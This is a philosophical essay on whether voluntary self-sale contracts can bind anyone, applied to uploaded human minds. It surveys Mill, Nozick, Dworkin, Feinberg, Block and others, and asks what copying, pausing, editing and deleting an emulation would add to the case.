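# Voluntary slavery contracts and uploaded human minds

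## What would an uploaded mind be selling?

In a voluntary slavery contract, or self-sale contract, a person gives someone else lasting ownership of themselves and gives up the power to withdraw. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a contract can bind anyone. John Stuart Mill thought it could not, and Robert Nozick thought a free society would allow it. Both had in mind a human being with one body, who could work in only one place at a time and would eventually die. A newer version of the question concerns uploaded minds, which are people whose brains run as software on a computer that somebody else may own. An uploaded mind could agree to things no worker has ever been able to offer, such as being copied a thousand times or being switched off for a long time until wages rise.

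### Emulations

An emulation is a working computer model of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson calls these models "ems" in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book-length forecast of an economy that runs on them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces the brain's outputs by reproducing its internal workings at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only needs to get the outputs right. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could write in the diarist's style, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*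 adds that a model without the memories of a specific individual is generic and not an upload of anybody, a condition that matters for contracts.

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers describes several ways to upload a mind. Technicians could freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer, destroying the brain in the process. They could replace a living person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts. Or they could scan a brain in fine detail from outside without harming the person, though no technology for that is in sight. A harmless scan would leave two minds with the same past. The original is the mind whose state is duplicated, and the copy is the new mind that starts from that state and then diverges. The original may itself be an uploaded mind.

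An emulation's host is whoever controls its hardware. The host can copy, pause, edit or delete the emulation, and can set its speed. Copying loads the emulation's state into blank hardware. The new mind has exactly the same memories and habits until its experiences differ from the original's. Pausing stops the computation but keeps the state, so the mind would not notice the pause until it resumed and saw that the date had changed. In Hanson's scheme, a "kilo-em" runs a thousand times faster than a human and a "milli-em" a thousand times slower.

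Editing changes the state itself. Hanson assumes that only a limited set of tweaks would work, because brains would remain poorly understood. Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine more thorough editing in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They tell the story of Emma, an emulation blended from the scans of thousands of volunteers, whose makers adjust her wiring by trial and error and modify her goals. Deleting erases the state, and how much is lost depends on what other copies exist. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save an archive copy at least once every five minutes of their own experience. Deleting an emulation with a recent archive would lose a few minutes of someone's life, but nobody would be left if every copy were deleted.

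Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a fly's. In September 2026 a group of laboratories published a wiring map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 124 million connections, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and the largest piece of one that anyone has imaged at the level of single synapses is about a cubic millimetre, as Zanichelli and colleagues report. A map is also far from a working model, because it counts the synapses between neurons but omits their exact strength and delay, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fly, in Michael Andregg's *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. Critics replied in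 *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* that Eon's brain model only chose among ready-made routines for walking, grooming and feeding. In *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the University of Washington made a virtual fly walk using a worm's wiring instead of a fly's. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and notes doubts about whether it is feasible. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a full fly or zebrafish emulation is three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away, though Bradley and Saad think AI could speed up the work.

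If an emulation felt nothing, selling one would be no more troubling than selling a spreadsheet. The dispute over self-sale therefore presupposes that an emulation is conscious and has the moral standing of a person. Chalmers defends the claim about consciousness with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons one by one with parts that respond to every input just as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about their experience. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish with the replacement of a single neuron or fade, so that at some stage the person saw in black and white while sincerely reporting full colour. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that consciousness remains. Some philosophers hold instead that only living tissue can be conscious. The argument also assumes that a computer can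 reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. If the argument succeeds, moral standing follows fairly easily, because the emulation would also have the person's memories, plans and attachments. For moral consideration, Bradley and Saad require only a non-negligible chance that the system has interests of its own.

### Slavery as a bundle of rights

*The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's essay against the economist Bryan Caplan's claim that ems would all be slaves, treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights. A slave is someone for whom another person owns all of these rights. The ability to leave is another such right. Hanson treats it as the main difference between a slave under a fairly lenient owner and a free worker in a traditional job, so the worker resembles the slave more when it is harder to change jobs.

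Hanson sorts allocations of these rights into four packages. Under full control, the owner decides nearly everything and uses pain, or the threat of it, to force specific acts that people hate, such as rowing a galley or digging in a silver mine. Under mixed control, the worker decides many details and keeps some income or status, and pain is rare. This was more common for domestic slaves and in complex jobs, where motivation matters more, and among slaves who had good opportunities for sabotage or escape. In the debt package, the person owes a sum but otherwise chooses their own job and home. Many slaves in southern American cities had a similar arrangement, paying their owners a fixed amount, a share of their earnings or both. In a ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the person or their associates, often on credit, so it too becomes a debt.

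Free people sell parts of the same bundle when they take jobs that resemble mixed control for a while, borrow money, or sell a percentage of their business income. The familiar forms of bound labour can be ranked by how hard they are to leave.

| Arrangement | Nearest package | Actions | Income | Pain | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Mixed control, for short periods | Employer directs working hours | Worker keeps the wage | Employer has no right to inflict it | Worker can quit |
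| Indenture | Mixed or full control, for a fixed term | Master directs the work | Master keeps the proceeds; servant gets passage and upkeep | Master may punish within legal limits | At the end of the term |
| Debt bondage | Mixed or full control, until repayment | Creditor directs the work | Creditor takes most of it against the debt | Creditor often threatens it | When the debt is gone, if ever |
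| Self-sale | Whichever the buyer prefers | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Only if the buyer agrees |

Despite its name, debt bondage does not belong under the debt package, because the labourer has to work for the creditor. Someone with a mortgage owes money but can work where they like. A bonded labourer's creditor may also set the wage and the interest, and can then keep the debt from ever being paid off.

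Hanson thinks that full control is the main reason to dislike slavery, and that the other packages are not strongly objectionable when people choose them freely. This seems too hasty for self-sale. A package describes how an owner is using the rights at present, and the buyer in a self-sale contract owns the whole bundle, so they can switch packages later, however mild the first one is. A slave in a southern city might hand over a weekly sum and otherwise run his own life, but his owner could sell him to a plantation the following month. An employee, by contrast, can resign if their boss becomes cruel.

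### Promises, waivers and transfers

A person can put themselves at someone else's disposal by making a promise, waiving a claim or transferring a right. Arguments about self-sale often go wrong by failing to distinguish between these.

A singer who promises to perform on Saturday gives the theatre a claim against her. If she stays at home, she has wronged the theatre and probably owes it money. But she still decides whether to sing, and the manager may not force her to perform.

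A patient who consents to surgery instead waives a claim. Cutting a person open is normally a serious wrong, but the patient's consent permits a particular surgeon to do it for a particular operation. It doesn't give the surgeon a right to insist that the patient turn up. Boxers also waive a claim, the one against being hit, when they agree to a fight.

Selling a house transfers control over it. The buyer can decide who comes in, sell that power to someone else, and ignore the seller's wishes. A self-sale contract tries to transfer control over a person in the same way. Employment contracts and prize fights do not require such a transfer, so someone can consistently accept them while believing that control over oneself is an inalienable right, one that its holder cannot give up or transfer even with full consent.

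Most waivers of claims over one's body are revocable. A boxer can stop between rounds, and a punch thrown after that is an assault. Some consent is irrevocable only because it cannot be withdrawn in practice. A patient under anaesthetic cannot call off the operation, and a skydiver cannot return to the plane, but nobody is overruling them. Consent is irrevocable in a stronger sense when the person objects later and the objection does not count. Self-sale contracts need consent of this stronger kind, because their purpose is to hold someone who has changed their mind.

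The difference between the two is smaller for an emulation. A paused mind cannot object, and an edited one may never want to. A host who prefers not to overrule a refusal could prevent it from occurring, with much the same result for the buyer.

### What only an emulation could sign away

Everything in a biological person's bundle is also in an emulation's, and four further rights come with the hardware.

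The right to control copying is the most valuable commercially. Hanson describes training an emulation for a job and then copying it a million times. An emulation could waive its objection to one copy, for one employer and one project, much as an actor licenses a recording. If it transferred the right entirely, the buyer could make any number of copies, start them decades later from an archive, and sell the file. Each copy would be a new person who remembers signing the contract. Hanson expects most emulations to fear that the theft of their minds could lead to torture and slavery, and a full transfer would give the buyer much of what a thief would want.

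A contract could permit only narrow edits, such as improving concentration during a shift. Drugs and training already do a little of this to biological workers, slowly and with uncertain results. A general right to edit would let the host change the preferences and loyalties the person would use to judge the contract itself. Slave owners used pain to give people a reason to comply because they could not directly change what those people wanted. A host with good enough editing tools could make an uploaded person comply without pain or any other incentive.

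Pausing can also harm an emulation, even though it suffers nothing while it is off, because the world goes on without it. An employer can save on hardware by pausing an emulation whenever there is no work for it, and after a subjective year the emulation may find that its friends have aged by thirty. Prisoners and sailors have lost years to other people's purposes, but they lived through those years and could write letters or plan for their return. An emulation that had signed over the right to pause it would have no say over which decades it was awake in.

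The right to delete an emulation has a partial precedent, because some countries let people agree to medical help in dying. An emulation could accept deletion as a routine term of work. For example, a task copy would be made for a short job and erased when it finished. A buyer with the rights to copy, edit and delete a worker could make a hundred copies, alter each one differently, keep the most obliging and erase the rest. If a worker refused a request, the buyer could restore a state saved before the refusal and put the request another way.

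Hanson expects that emulations would usually have a right to suicide. Enslaved people could at least deprive an owner of their labour by dying. An emulation that had signed over the right to be copied could not count on this, because the buyer could immediately start its latest archived copy, which would not remember wanting to die.

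## Why did Mill reject self-sale?

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues that a society may force its members to do something to prevent harm to others, but not merely for their own good. He thinks, for example, that the police should normally leave a drunkard alone, and that a man who has heard that a bridge is dangerous should still be free to cross it. In his last chapter, he nevertheless defends the practice, common to most "civilised countries" of his time, of treating a self-sale as void. This seems to conflict with his rule, because the person who suffers from a self-sale is the person who chose it.

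### The argument in steps

1. When a choice concerns only the chooser, other people should normally leave it alone. The choice is evidence that the person finds the thing desirable, or at least endurable, and people generally do best when they pursue their good in their own way.
2. In a lasting arrangement, the evidence continues for as long as the person is free to leave. A servant who could quit and stays is showing that the job is still tolerable.
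3. Someone who sells themselves into slavery uses their liberty once and gives up every later use of it.
4. The sale therefore defeats the purpose of letting people dispose of their own lives. It also cuts off the evidence, because a slave's presence on an estate shows nothing about whether the life suits them.
5. The principle of liberty therefore gives no reason to uphold the contract, and courts should treat it as void.

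Mill gives two arguments against self-sale, which he does not separate. The first is that society lets people direct their own lives so that they can go on doing so, and selling oneself into slavery puts an end to that. The second is that a person's remaining in an arrangement is not evidence that it is good for them if they have no way out.

Mill had already given a version of the argument about evidence in his *Principles of Political Economy*, in a passage Gerald Dworkin quotes in *Paternalism*. Mill says that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but that this presumption fails when someone decides irrevocably what will be best for them at a distant time. They are judging before they have any experience of the thing, and they cannot reverse the judgement if experience later shows it was wrong.

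The conclusion is more modest than a ban because, as Feinberg (1983) points out in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, a state that refuses to recognise slavery contracts does not punish anyone for signing one. It withholds a legal service, as it does when it declines to register a marriage of three people. Someone who wants to live as another person's slave can still obey every order for the rest of their life. But they can leave if they change their mind, and the contract gives the master no defence against charges of assault or false imprisonment.

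This modest remedy works for a human slave, who can walk away once the courts stop helping the master. An emulation runs on the buyer's hardware and cannot leave unless somebody moves its file. Declaring its contract void would change little unless a court also ordered the host to release it.

### Marriage, service and other lasting engagements

Mill thought that the reasons against enforcing slavery contracts had a "far wider application", limited only by the necessities of life, which require everyone to accept some restrictions on their freedom. He thought that two people who have bound themselves to each other in a matter that affects nobody else should be able to release each other by agreement. He also doubted that any contract, except one about money or money's worth, should leave a person with no liberty at all to back out if the other refuses to release them.

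Mill cites Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian scholar and statesman, who had gone further in *The Sphere and Duties of Government*. Humboldt thought courts should never enforce a contract that ends in slavery, because it makes a person a tool for someone else's designs. For milder contracts of personal service, he proposed a time limit based on the severity of the restriction and the nature of the work. Either party could then leave unless they had renewed the contract, even if they had waived this right at the start. He thought either spouse should be able to end a marriage at any time without giving a reason. Transfers of property, however, should stay binding, because undoing them would disrupt trade and enforcing them rarely stunts anyone's development. Time limits for emulations would have to account for their speed, since an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would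 experience a one-year contract as a thousand years of service.

Mill thought Humboldt had made marriage too simple. If I encourage you to rely on me, and you stake part of your plan of life on my doing what I said, I owe you something, and any children have claims too. But Mill denied that such obligations could require anyone to carry out the contract "at all costs to the happiness of the reluctant party". He thought they should have little effect on the legal freedom to leave, though they matter a great deal to whether leaving is right. By the same reasoning, a buyer who has paid for a slave in advance may have a grievance when the slave leaves, and perhaps a claim to the money, but no claim to the person.

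### Was Mill being paternalist?

Dworkin defines paternalism, roughly, as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that refer only to that person's own welfare, interests or values. He treats Mill's refusal to uphold a self-sale as the one exception Mill made to his ban on paternalism. He also thinks Mill's point about evidence is irrelevant. A slave's later captivity may reveal nothing about what suits him, but the courts must decide whether to respect the choice he is making now. He makes that choice freely, and he may be right that it serves his interests. For example, he may be selling himself to pay for his daughter's operation.

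Dworkin thinks the main reason for refusing is to preserve the man's ability to make choices later. He draws from this the narrow principle that paternalism is justified only when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person it restricts. He argues that rational people, knowing they are prone to fear, temptation and ignorance, would also agree to a kind of insurance policy against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. For suicide, he suggests an enforced waiting period, or perhaps a board that has to talk to the person but cannot stop them. He also wants the state to use the least restrictive measure that will work. For self-sale, a waiting period would protect only those sellers who changed their minds before it ended.

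In *Mill versus paternalism*, Richard Arneson (1980) aimed to show that Mill's absolute ban on paternalism could survive its critics at the time and was more appealing than the substitutes that Dworkin and Feinberg had offered. He distinguishes freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, from autonomy, the right to make voluntary choices about one's own affairs and take responsibility for the results. Forcing someone to keep their options open may add to their freedom but always takes away from their autonomy, because somebody else has made the decision.

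The distinction makes the slavery passage look odd beside what Mill says about Mormon polygamy. Mill thought polygamy riveted the chains on half the community, but he would not suppress it, because the women entered it as voluntarily as women entered any other marriage. In a passage Feinberg quotes, Arneson compares such a wife to someone who contracts into slavery on a smaller scale. She is not free, but if nobody coerced her, she is living a fate she chose. It is hard to see why Mill should respect her choice and not the slave's, unless it matters that the slave gives up all freedom.

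Feinberg carries the idea of autonomy further than Arneson, in his 1983 article and again in *Harm to Self*, part of his treatise on the limits of the criminal law. He models a person's authority over their own life on the sovereignty of a state. If the Canadian parliament voted unanimously to join the United States and other powers blocked the union with threats, they would violate Canada's sovereignty, even if they did it to protect Canadian independence. Similarly, Feinberg argues, a competent adult who voluntarily gives up his freedom, or even his right to govern himself, is acting within his rights. He thinks Mill's passage is most naturally read as an appeal to the seller's own good, of which freedom is a very important part. On that reading, Mill relied on a paternalist reason that the rest of his theory rules out.

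Feinberg nevertheless opposes enforcing these contracts, and he tries to justify this without paternalism. He relies partly on the test of voluntariness from *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*. Under this test, the state may stop people from harming themselves when their choice is substantially less than voluntary, or detain them briefly to find out whether the choice is voluntary. If hardly anyone in their right mind would do something, officials may presume that a person who tries to do it is misinformed, under pressure or unwell until the evidence shows otherwise. This would block most self-sales, though Feinberg does not think it would block them all. Some people might want servitude as a religious discipline, which he considers no crazier than living as a hermit in the desert.

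Feinberg's other reason is the burden that enforcement would place on other people. The hermit type needs no contract, since he can simply serve. A contract matters when the buyer has already paid, for instance by giving ten million dollars to a cause the seller cares about, and the seller later wants to leave. Courts would then have to send runaways back in irons, permit manhunts and prosecute anyone who had helped them escape. Feinberg thinks the public can refuse to take part in this for its own sake and for the sake of the helpers, whatever would be best for the slave. This is a good argument for human beings, but it protects an uploaded mind much less, because nobody has to hunt for a worker stored on the buyer's server and the public would not see the contract being enforced.

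Arneson later changed sides, arguing in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that any right people have to dispose of their own lives cannot be absolute. He calls it "fanaticism" to refuse to interfere when doing so would barely reduce a person's control over their life and would spare them an enormous loss. Voiding a self-sale is a plausible example of such interference, since it removes a single option and may save someone decades of misery.

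### The slave who changes his mind

Mill can also be read as making no exception. C. L. Ten explains this reading in a chapter on the Victorian Web titled *Weak Paternalism*. A man who sold himself a few years ago might now detest his condition and refuse to go on because the work is ruining his health. If the slaveholder takes him to court and wins, the law helps one person harm another who does not want to be harmed. A judge who refuses to enforce the contract protects the man from harm by someone else, which Mill's rule allows. Saunders's *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle* makes a related proposal, that Mill should have allowed society to intervene only to prevent harm without consent, whoever suffers it.

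The answer then depends on whether the man's earlier signature counts as consent to what is happening now. Feinberg's theory inclines him to think it does. If the earlier and later decisions are equally voluntary, he leans towards the earlier one, because a person who can bind himself has the right to give up his freedom to change his mind later. Arneson illustrates this with young smokers, who may know they will regret the habit at sixty. On Feinberg's view, their future regret gives nobody a right to stop them.

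Ten's reading fits the text better than the others because it explains why Mill goes straight on from slavery to the freedom to back out of other engagements. If Mill had worried only about people ending up with too little freedom, the power to retract would have mattered less to him. The reading needs a limit, since a debtor who no longer wants to pay is also an unwilling victim of enforcement. Ten sets the limit by weighing the harms, arguing that perpetual slavery is so grave that courts have sufficient reason to refuse to enforce it, while the case for releasing an ordinary debtor is much weaker.

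Mill's passage has continued to attract attention, and David Archard devoted a whole article, *Freedom Not to be Free* (1990), to the slavery contract. Ellerman looks beyond Mill. In *Inalienable Rights* (2010), he finds the usual liberal arguments against self-sale rather superficial and turns to an older theory of inalienable rights.

### Suicide and long commitments

One objection to Mill's argument is that it also applies to choices other than slavery. If a choice need not be respected because it ends all future liberty, then neither need suicide, which is a clearer case because a slave may one day go free. Long commitments also hand over a large part of someone's future, yet most people think at least some of them should be binding.

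The best reply to the objection about suicide is that Mill was asking what courts should enforce. A person who kills themselves does not ask a court to enforce anything, and nobody overrules a later objection from them. A closer parallel to self-sale would be a contract that allowed another person to kill the signatory next March, even if the signatory objected by then. Mill's reasoning rightly counts against enforcing that contract. People can accept this and still think that adults have a right to end their own lives.

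The reply rescues the argument about evidence and later refusal, but not the argument about purpose. If liberty matters because people go on using it, death ends its use as surely as slavery does. Anyone who relies on this reply should therefore put less weight on Mill's remark that it is not freedom to be allowed to alienate one's freedom. Dworkin already suspected that this remark blurs the meaning of "freedom".

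It may also seem strange for the law to tolerate a death but refuse to uphold a lifetime of mild servitude. Ten raises a similar worry about Donald Regan's suggestion that a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet harms another person, his later self. A fatal crash leaves no later self, so on Regan's account the worst accidents harm nobody else. This is a serious problem for a theory meant to justify helmet laws, but less of a problem for Mill. He can agree that death is worse than mild servitude, because his objection to the slavery contract concerns others holding a person against that person's will.

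Mill accepted much of the objection as it applies to long commitments, and he wanted people to have some freedom to back out of nearly all personal engagements. But such engagements still differ from self-sale because they are partial and temporary. Someone who signs up for three years can judge again at the end, knowing what the work is like. C. L. Ten would even enforce a "slavery" contract if it came up for renewal often and limited what the master could demand without the slave's present consent. No sharp line separates acceptable terms from unacceptable ones, and a term of forty years is barely better than a permanent one. Humboldt's solution was to have the state set a maximum length.

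Some brief commitments are acceptable even though they override a later refusal. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while the Sirens sang. Dworkin and Feinberg both think the sailors were right to keep him there. But the arrangement lasted only until the ship had passed, and Odysseus had asked for it because he knew the song would cloud his judgement. By contrast, a slave who wants to leave after three years in a mine is basing his judgement on what he has learned about mining.

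### One copy sold, another kept in an archive

Emulations let us ask how much of Mill's objection depends on the loss of liberty being permanent. Suppose an emulation named Nadia saves her state to an archive and arranges for it to start in ten years as a free person, with money in the bank. A minute later she signs herself over to a buyer for good. The Nadia who signed is the one who works for the buyer, so the case does not depend on whether a contract binds copies of the person who signed it.

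Mill argued that a person who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his liberty. Whether Nadia does too depends on whom "Nadia" refers to. In ten years, someone with her memories and ambitions will be taking jobs and quitting them. If "Nadia" covers everyone who continues from her, she has given up only part of her future liberty, like a woman who owns two houses and sells one. If the name refers only to the mind now working for the buyer, she has given up all of it.

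The argument about purpose and Dworkin's principle both depend on which of these is right. If the individual whose freedom Dworkin wants to preserve includes every copy, the sale could leave her with more freedom overall, because the price might pay for ten free Nadias to run. His principle would then give no reason to void the contract, even though one Nadia would be unable to leave.

The argument about evidence gives the same result either way. The sold copy's presence on the buyer's server does not show that she finds life there endurable. The archived copy cannot show this either, because it is switched off and will know nothing about working for this buyer when it wakes. Nadia may have found the bargain attractive beforehand, since she could look forward to the free life as well as the bound one. But that shows only how she felt when she signed, and a person who sells himself into ordinary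 slavery also likes the bargain when he signs.

Mill would have had a simpler objection if Nadia had stayed free and sold a new copy of herself instead, at least once the copy had become a separate person. He held that nobody should be free to do as they like "in acting for another" on the pretext that the other's affairs are their own. His example was fathers' power over their children, which people defended as if the children were literally part of their fathers.

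Suppose a fire destroys the archive in the third year. The sold copy's working day does not change, and she may never hear about the fire. If the contract were void only when every copy had lost its liberty, it would have been valid until the fire and void from then on. A judge who heard her ask to leave would first have to find out whether a disk in another city was intact. That seems absurd, and it suggests that permanence matters less to the case against self-sale than the lack of a way out. Mill's worry would apply in a small way to a thirty-day sale with no right to leave, but not at all to a copy who worked for the same buyer for a thousand years and could have left in any month.

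## Why did Nozick permit self-sale?

Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher at Harvard, thought people should be free to do as they like with themselves and their property so long as they respect other people's rights, and that the state should do little more than protect those rights. He addresses self-sale in a few lines of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in a chapter about utopia. There he imagines a country of many different communities, which people can join or leave as they please. A central authority stops the communities from invading one another and protects each person's right to leave. Nozick asks whether this framework should stay voluntary for ever, since that would rule out some ways of living. He compares this to asking whether a free system would let an individual sell himself into slavery. "I believe that it would," he writes, adding that other writers disagree.

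Nozick also says that a free system would let someone permanently commit to never selling himself, and that nobody may make certain choices for anyone else. If every adult contracted out of the framework, it would start working again when the next generation came of age.

Nozick gives no argument for permitting self-sale, as Frederick (2014) points out in *Voluntary Slavery*. He also never tried to develop the views in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*. Readers have to piece together his reasoning from the book's earlier chapters.

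### Ownership, transfer and consent

The usual starting point is self-ownership, the idea that people have the same kind of rights over their bodies and labour as an owner has over a thing. Libertarians use it to explain why forced slavery is wrong. In a passage quoted in the Mises Review, the philosopher Edward Feser argues that even a kind master wrongs a slave, because the slave already owns himself.

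Nozick holds that someone is entitled to a thing if they justly acquired it when nobody owned it, or received it through a just transfer from someone who was entitled to it. He doesn't also require that the resulting distribution look fair. So if I own myself and justly transfer myself to you, you are entitled to me.

Nozick permitted self-sale because he thought consent makes the transfer just. He pictures a person's rights as a border around them and says "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings". John Locke thought some permissions are invalid. On his view, you cannot authorise someone to kill you, for example, because you have no right to kill yourself. Nozick replies that a person may do anything to himself, or let others do it, unless he has promised a third party not to. He doesn't defend this at length, and invites readers who disagree to set the issue aside.

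Nozick's argument has a gap between its last two steps. Someone who lets others cross their border only waives a claim against them. A buyer who wants to hold a person who has changed their mind needs that person to have transferred rights over themselves, and Nozick never argues that people can do this.

Nozick comes closest to treating people as transferable property in a satirical story about the origin of the modern state. In it, some people raise money by selling shares in themselves. They sell separate rights, such as the right to decide what job they will try or where they will live. Some end up under the control of one or two shareholders. Nozick says this domination is not unjust, since it came about by voluntary exchanges from a just starting point, though some people find it intolerable. Later sellers limit how many shares one buyer can hold, ownership spreads, and eventually everyone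 owns one share in everyone, which amounts to a democracy with very wide powers.

The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) calls critics incautious for reading this story as a defence of self-sale. It reads the story as an allegory of how state power grows, and says that slavery is incompatible with Nozick's view of rights as inviolable. The book is right about the point of the story, but Nozick's utopia chapter permits self-sale outright. This doesn't obviously contradict his view of rights, because in his theory an inviolable right is one that other people may not override, and its holder can still give it up.

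It is less clear that Nozick wanted anyone to enforce the sale. In the share-selling story there are "at most only a few complete slaves", perhaps because nobody sells every right or because the agencies that protect people's rights refuse to enforce such contracts. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* points to one passage in the book suggesting that a person can have a right without being permitted to enforce it. If a slave owner's right were like that, the slave could walk away, and the permission to sell oneself would have little effect.

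### From wages to lifetime sale

In *The Libertarian Case for Slavery*, Philmore (1982) tries to supply the missing argument by starting from ordinary jobs. The owner of a machine can rent it out or sell it, but a worker can only rent himself out. Philmore quotes the economist James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, who thought that an employer and a slave owner both buy labour and differ only in how much they buy at once. Philmore asks why, if it is acceptable to sell a year of labour, it is not acceptable to sell forty.

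Philmore thinks some people would want to sell themselves for the security. A business owner already takes on risk for employees by paying them a fixed wage whether or not the product sells. Someone who hates risk and has no savings might want to go further and exchange a lifetime of work for a lifetime of food, housing and care. Philmore calls this "warranteeism", a name taken from the pro-slavery writer Henry Hughes.

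Roman law recognised self-sale, and in 1858 the North Carolina legislature passed a bill allowing Emily Hooper, a Black citizen of Liberia, to become the slave of her former owner. These precedents are poor evidence that free people want such contracts, since Black people in the American South had few legal protections to lose. Philmore concedes that the racism of these laws would have no place in a libertarian society.

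Philmore also appeals to a theorem proved by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu. Under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. One condition is that people can trade every good and service in advance, including all their future labour. The proof no longer works if the law bans people from selling all their future labour, but this doesn't show that the ban makes anyone worse off. The model also leaves out the main worry about these contracts, that the slave may change his mind, because it assumes that each person has a single fixed ranking of everything they might do or consume.

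Wage labour and slavery also differ in more than duration. Frederick defines a slavery contract by four conditions:

1. The slave has a legal duty to obey all the owner's commands.
2. The slave cannot end this duty.
3. The owner can end it.
4. The owner may use force, or hire others to use it, to make the slave obey.

An employee only has to follow job-related orders during working hours. She can quit, though she may owe compensation, and her boss may not force her to return. Even a forty-year job on these terms would therefore not be slavery.

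Philmore's own contract fails the second condition too. A worker could leave at any time by paying damages, in instalments if necessary. For example, someone paid 10,000 grams of gold for a lifetime's service would return a share of it. This makes the proposal much easier to accept, but because the worker keeps the power to withdraw, Philmore is defending a very long employment contract with damages for leaving early.

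"J. Philmore" was a pseudonym of David Ellerman, who did not believe the conclusion. Ellerman (1995), in *The Libertarian Case for Slavery (A Spoof on Nozick)*, explains that he took the name from the unknown author of a 1760 antislavery pamphlet. He wanted to show that the standard liberal objections to self-sale are weak, so that readers would look for a better one. He thinks this better objection also condemns employment. Most readers missed the irony. A follow-up article in the same journal agreed with Philmore and suggested that the contract might be more useful in the Third World. John Rawls responded only by asking for the source of one of the jokes.

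### Block's sick child

The economist Walter Block defends voluntary slavery contracts. In *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability* (2003), he argues that owning something includes being able to sell it, so if I can't sell something, I don't fully own it. A law against self-sale therefore takes away part of people's ownership of themselves. Block acknowledges that most libertarians disagree with him, and names Nozick as the only other libertarian writer he knows of who agrees.

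Block's main example is a poor man whose child has a fatal disease. The cure costs a million dollars. A rich man has long wanted the father as a slave whom he could order about and even kill on a whim, and he will pay the million for him. The father values the child's life above his own freedom and wants to accept. But if the police will protect the father when he runs away, the rich man has no reason to pay, and the child dies. Block also thinks that a slave who takes the money and escapes has stolen it, just as if he had broken into the buyer's vault.

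The argument about ownership is weaker than the example. People often have something they can't sell. A citizen, for instance, can use her vote however she likes but can't sell it. Block could say that the citizen doesn't fully own her vote, but then an opponent can say that people don't fully own themselves in this sense either, and that they have every right over themselves except the right to sell the whole. To answer this, Block needs a reason why people should have that last right too. Self-ownership can't be the reason, because the dispute is about what self-ownership includes.

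The sick child example shows that refusing to enforce the contract can deprive someone of what they care about most. Gerald Dworkin's example of a father who sells himself to pay for his daughter's operation raises the same problem for paternalists. Vandenberg and Block (2022), in *The Case in Favor of the Voluntary Slave Contract*, add a scientist who sells himself to fund fifty billion dollars of research into a possible cure for cancer. This example is less persuasive, partly because several investors could share the cost, as they admit. An investor who wanted a cure would also have little reason to insist on owning the scientist.

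### Kershnar's waivers

In *A liberal argument for slavery*, the philosopher Stephen Kershnar (2003) tries to defend slavery contracts without claiming that people are property. He says that such a contract involves two rights, the right not to be enslaved and the right not to give out a benefit. A person can waive either right, and he argues that voluntarily waiving both does not add up to a violation. Since liberals presume in favour of freedom of contract, he thinks they should permit slavery contracts unless there is a good reason against them. He accepts that allowing these contracts might have bad consequences, but thinks this alone is not enough for a liberal to ban them.

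He suggests that the contract might be useful in criminal justice. A victim's representative or the state could give up its claim to a harsh punishment if the offender agreed to become a slave. Unlike Block's father, the offender may already be about to lose his liberty, so slavery could be the milder option. However, a state that profited from the slaves would have a reason to threaten harsher punishments.

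An argument from waivers assumes less than one from ownership, but it doesn't obviously justify as much. If the offender withdraws his waiver a month later, as a boxer can between rounds, the buyer needs some further reason to keep him.

### Desperate sellers

Nozick thinks a choice can be voluntary even when the alternatives are terrible, as long as everyone who limited the person's options acted within their rights, or nature limited them. This matters for self-sale because anyone who would sell themselves is probably desperate, which raises doubts about whether they choose freely. He imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who all rank the other sex in the same order. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until only the two least desirable people remain. Each would have preferred any of the other 25, but they still marry voluntarily, because the others had a right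 to turn them down. He applies the same reasoning to a worker who must take a job or starve.

Under this test, whether a contract is voluntary depends on who is to blame for the pressure to sign, not on how strong the pressure is. If the child in Block's example caught the disease by chance, the father signs voluntarily. If a factory illegally poisoned the child, he may not be signing voluntarily, though he is just as desperate and the contract is the same. The test is also stricter than it looks. Many poor people are poor partly because someone stole land from their ancestors or illegally kept them out of good jobs. By Nozick's own standard, it is doubtful that they could sell themselves voluntarily.

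A voluntary deal that benefits both sides can still be exploitative. Suppose a boat owner finds a drowning swimmer and offers to rescue her in exchange for her house. She is better off accepting, but he has taken unfair advantage of her. Vandenberg and Block reply that the buyer didn't cause the parent's trouble and is the parent's benefactor. Kershnar thinks it is unclear that the slavery contract is exploitative in the bad sense. Nozick doubted that anyone had an acceptable theory of a fair price.

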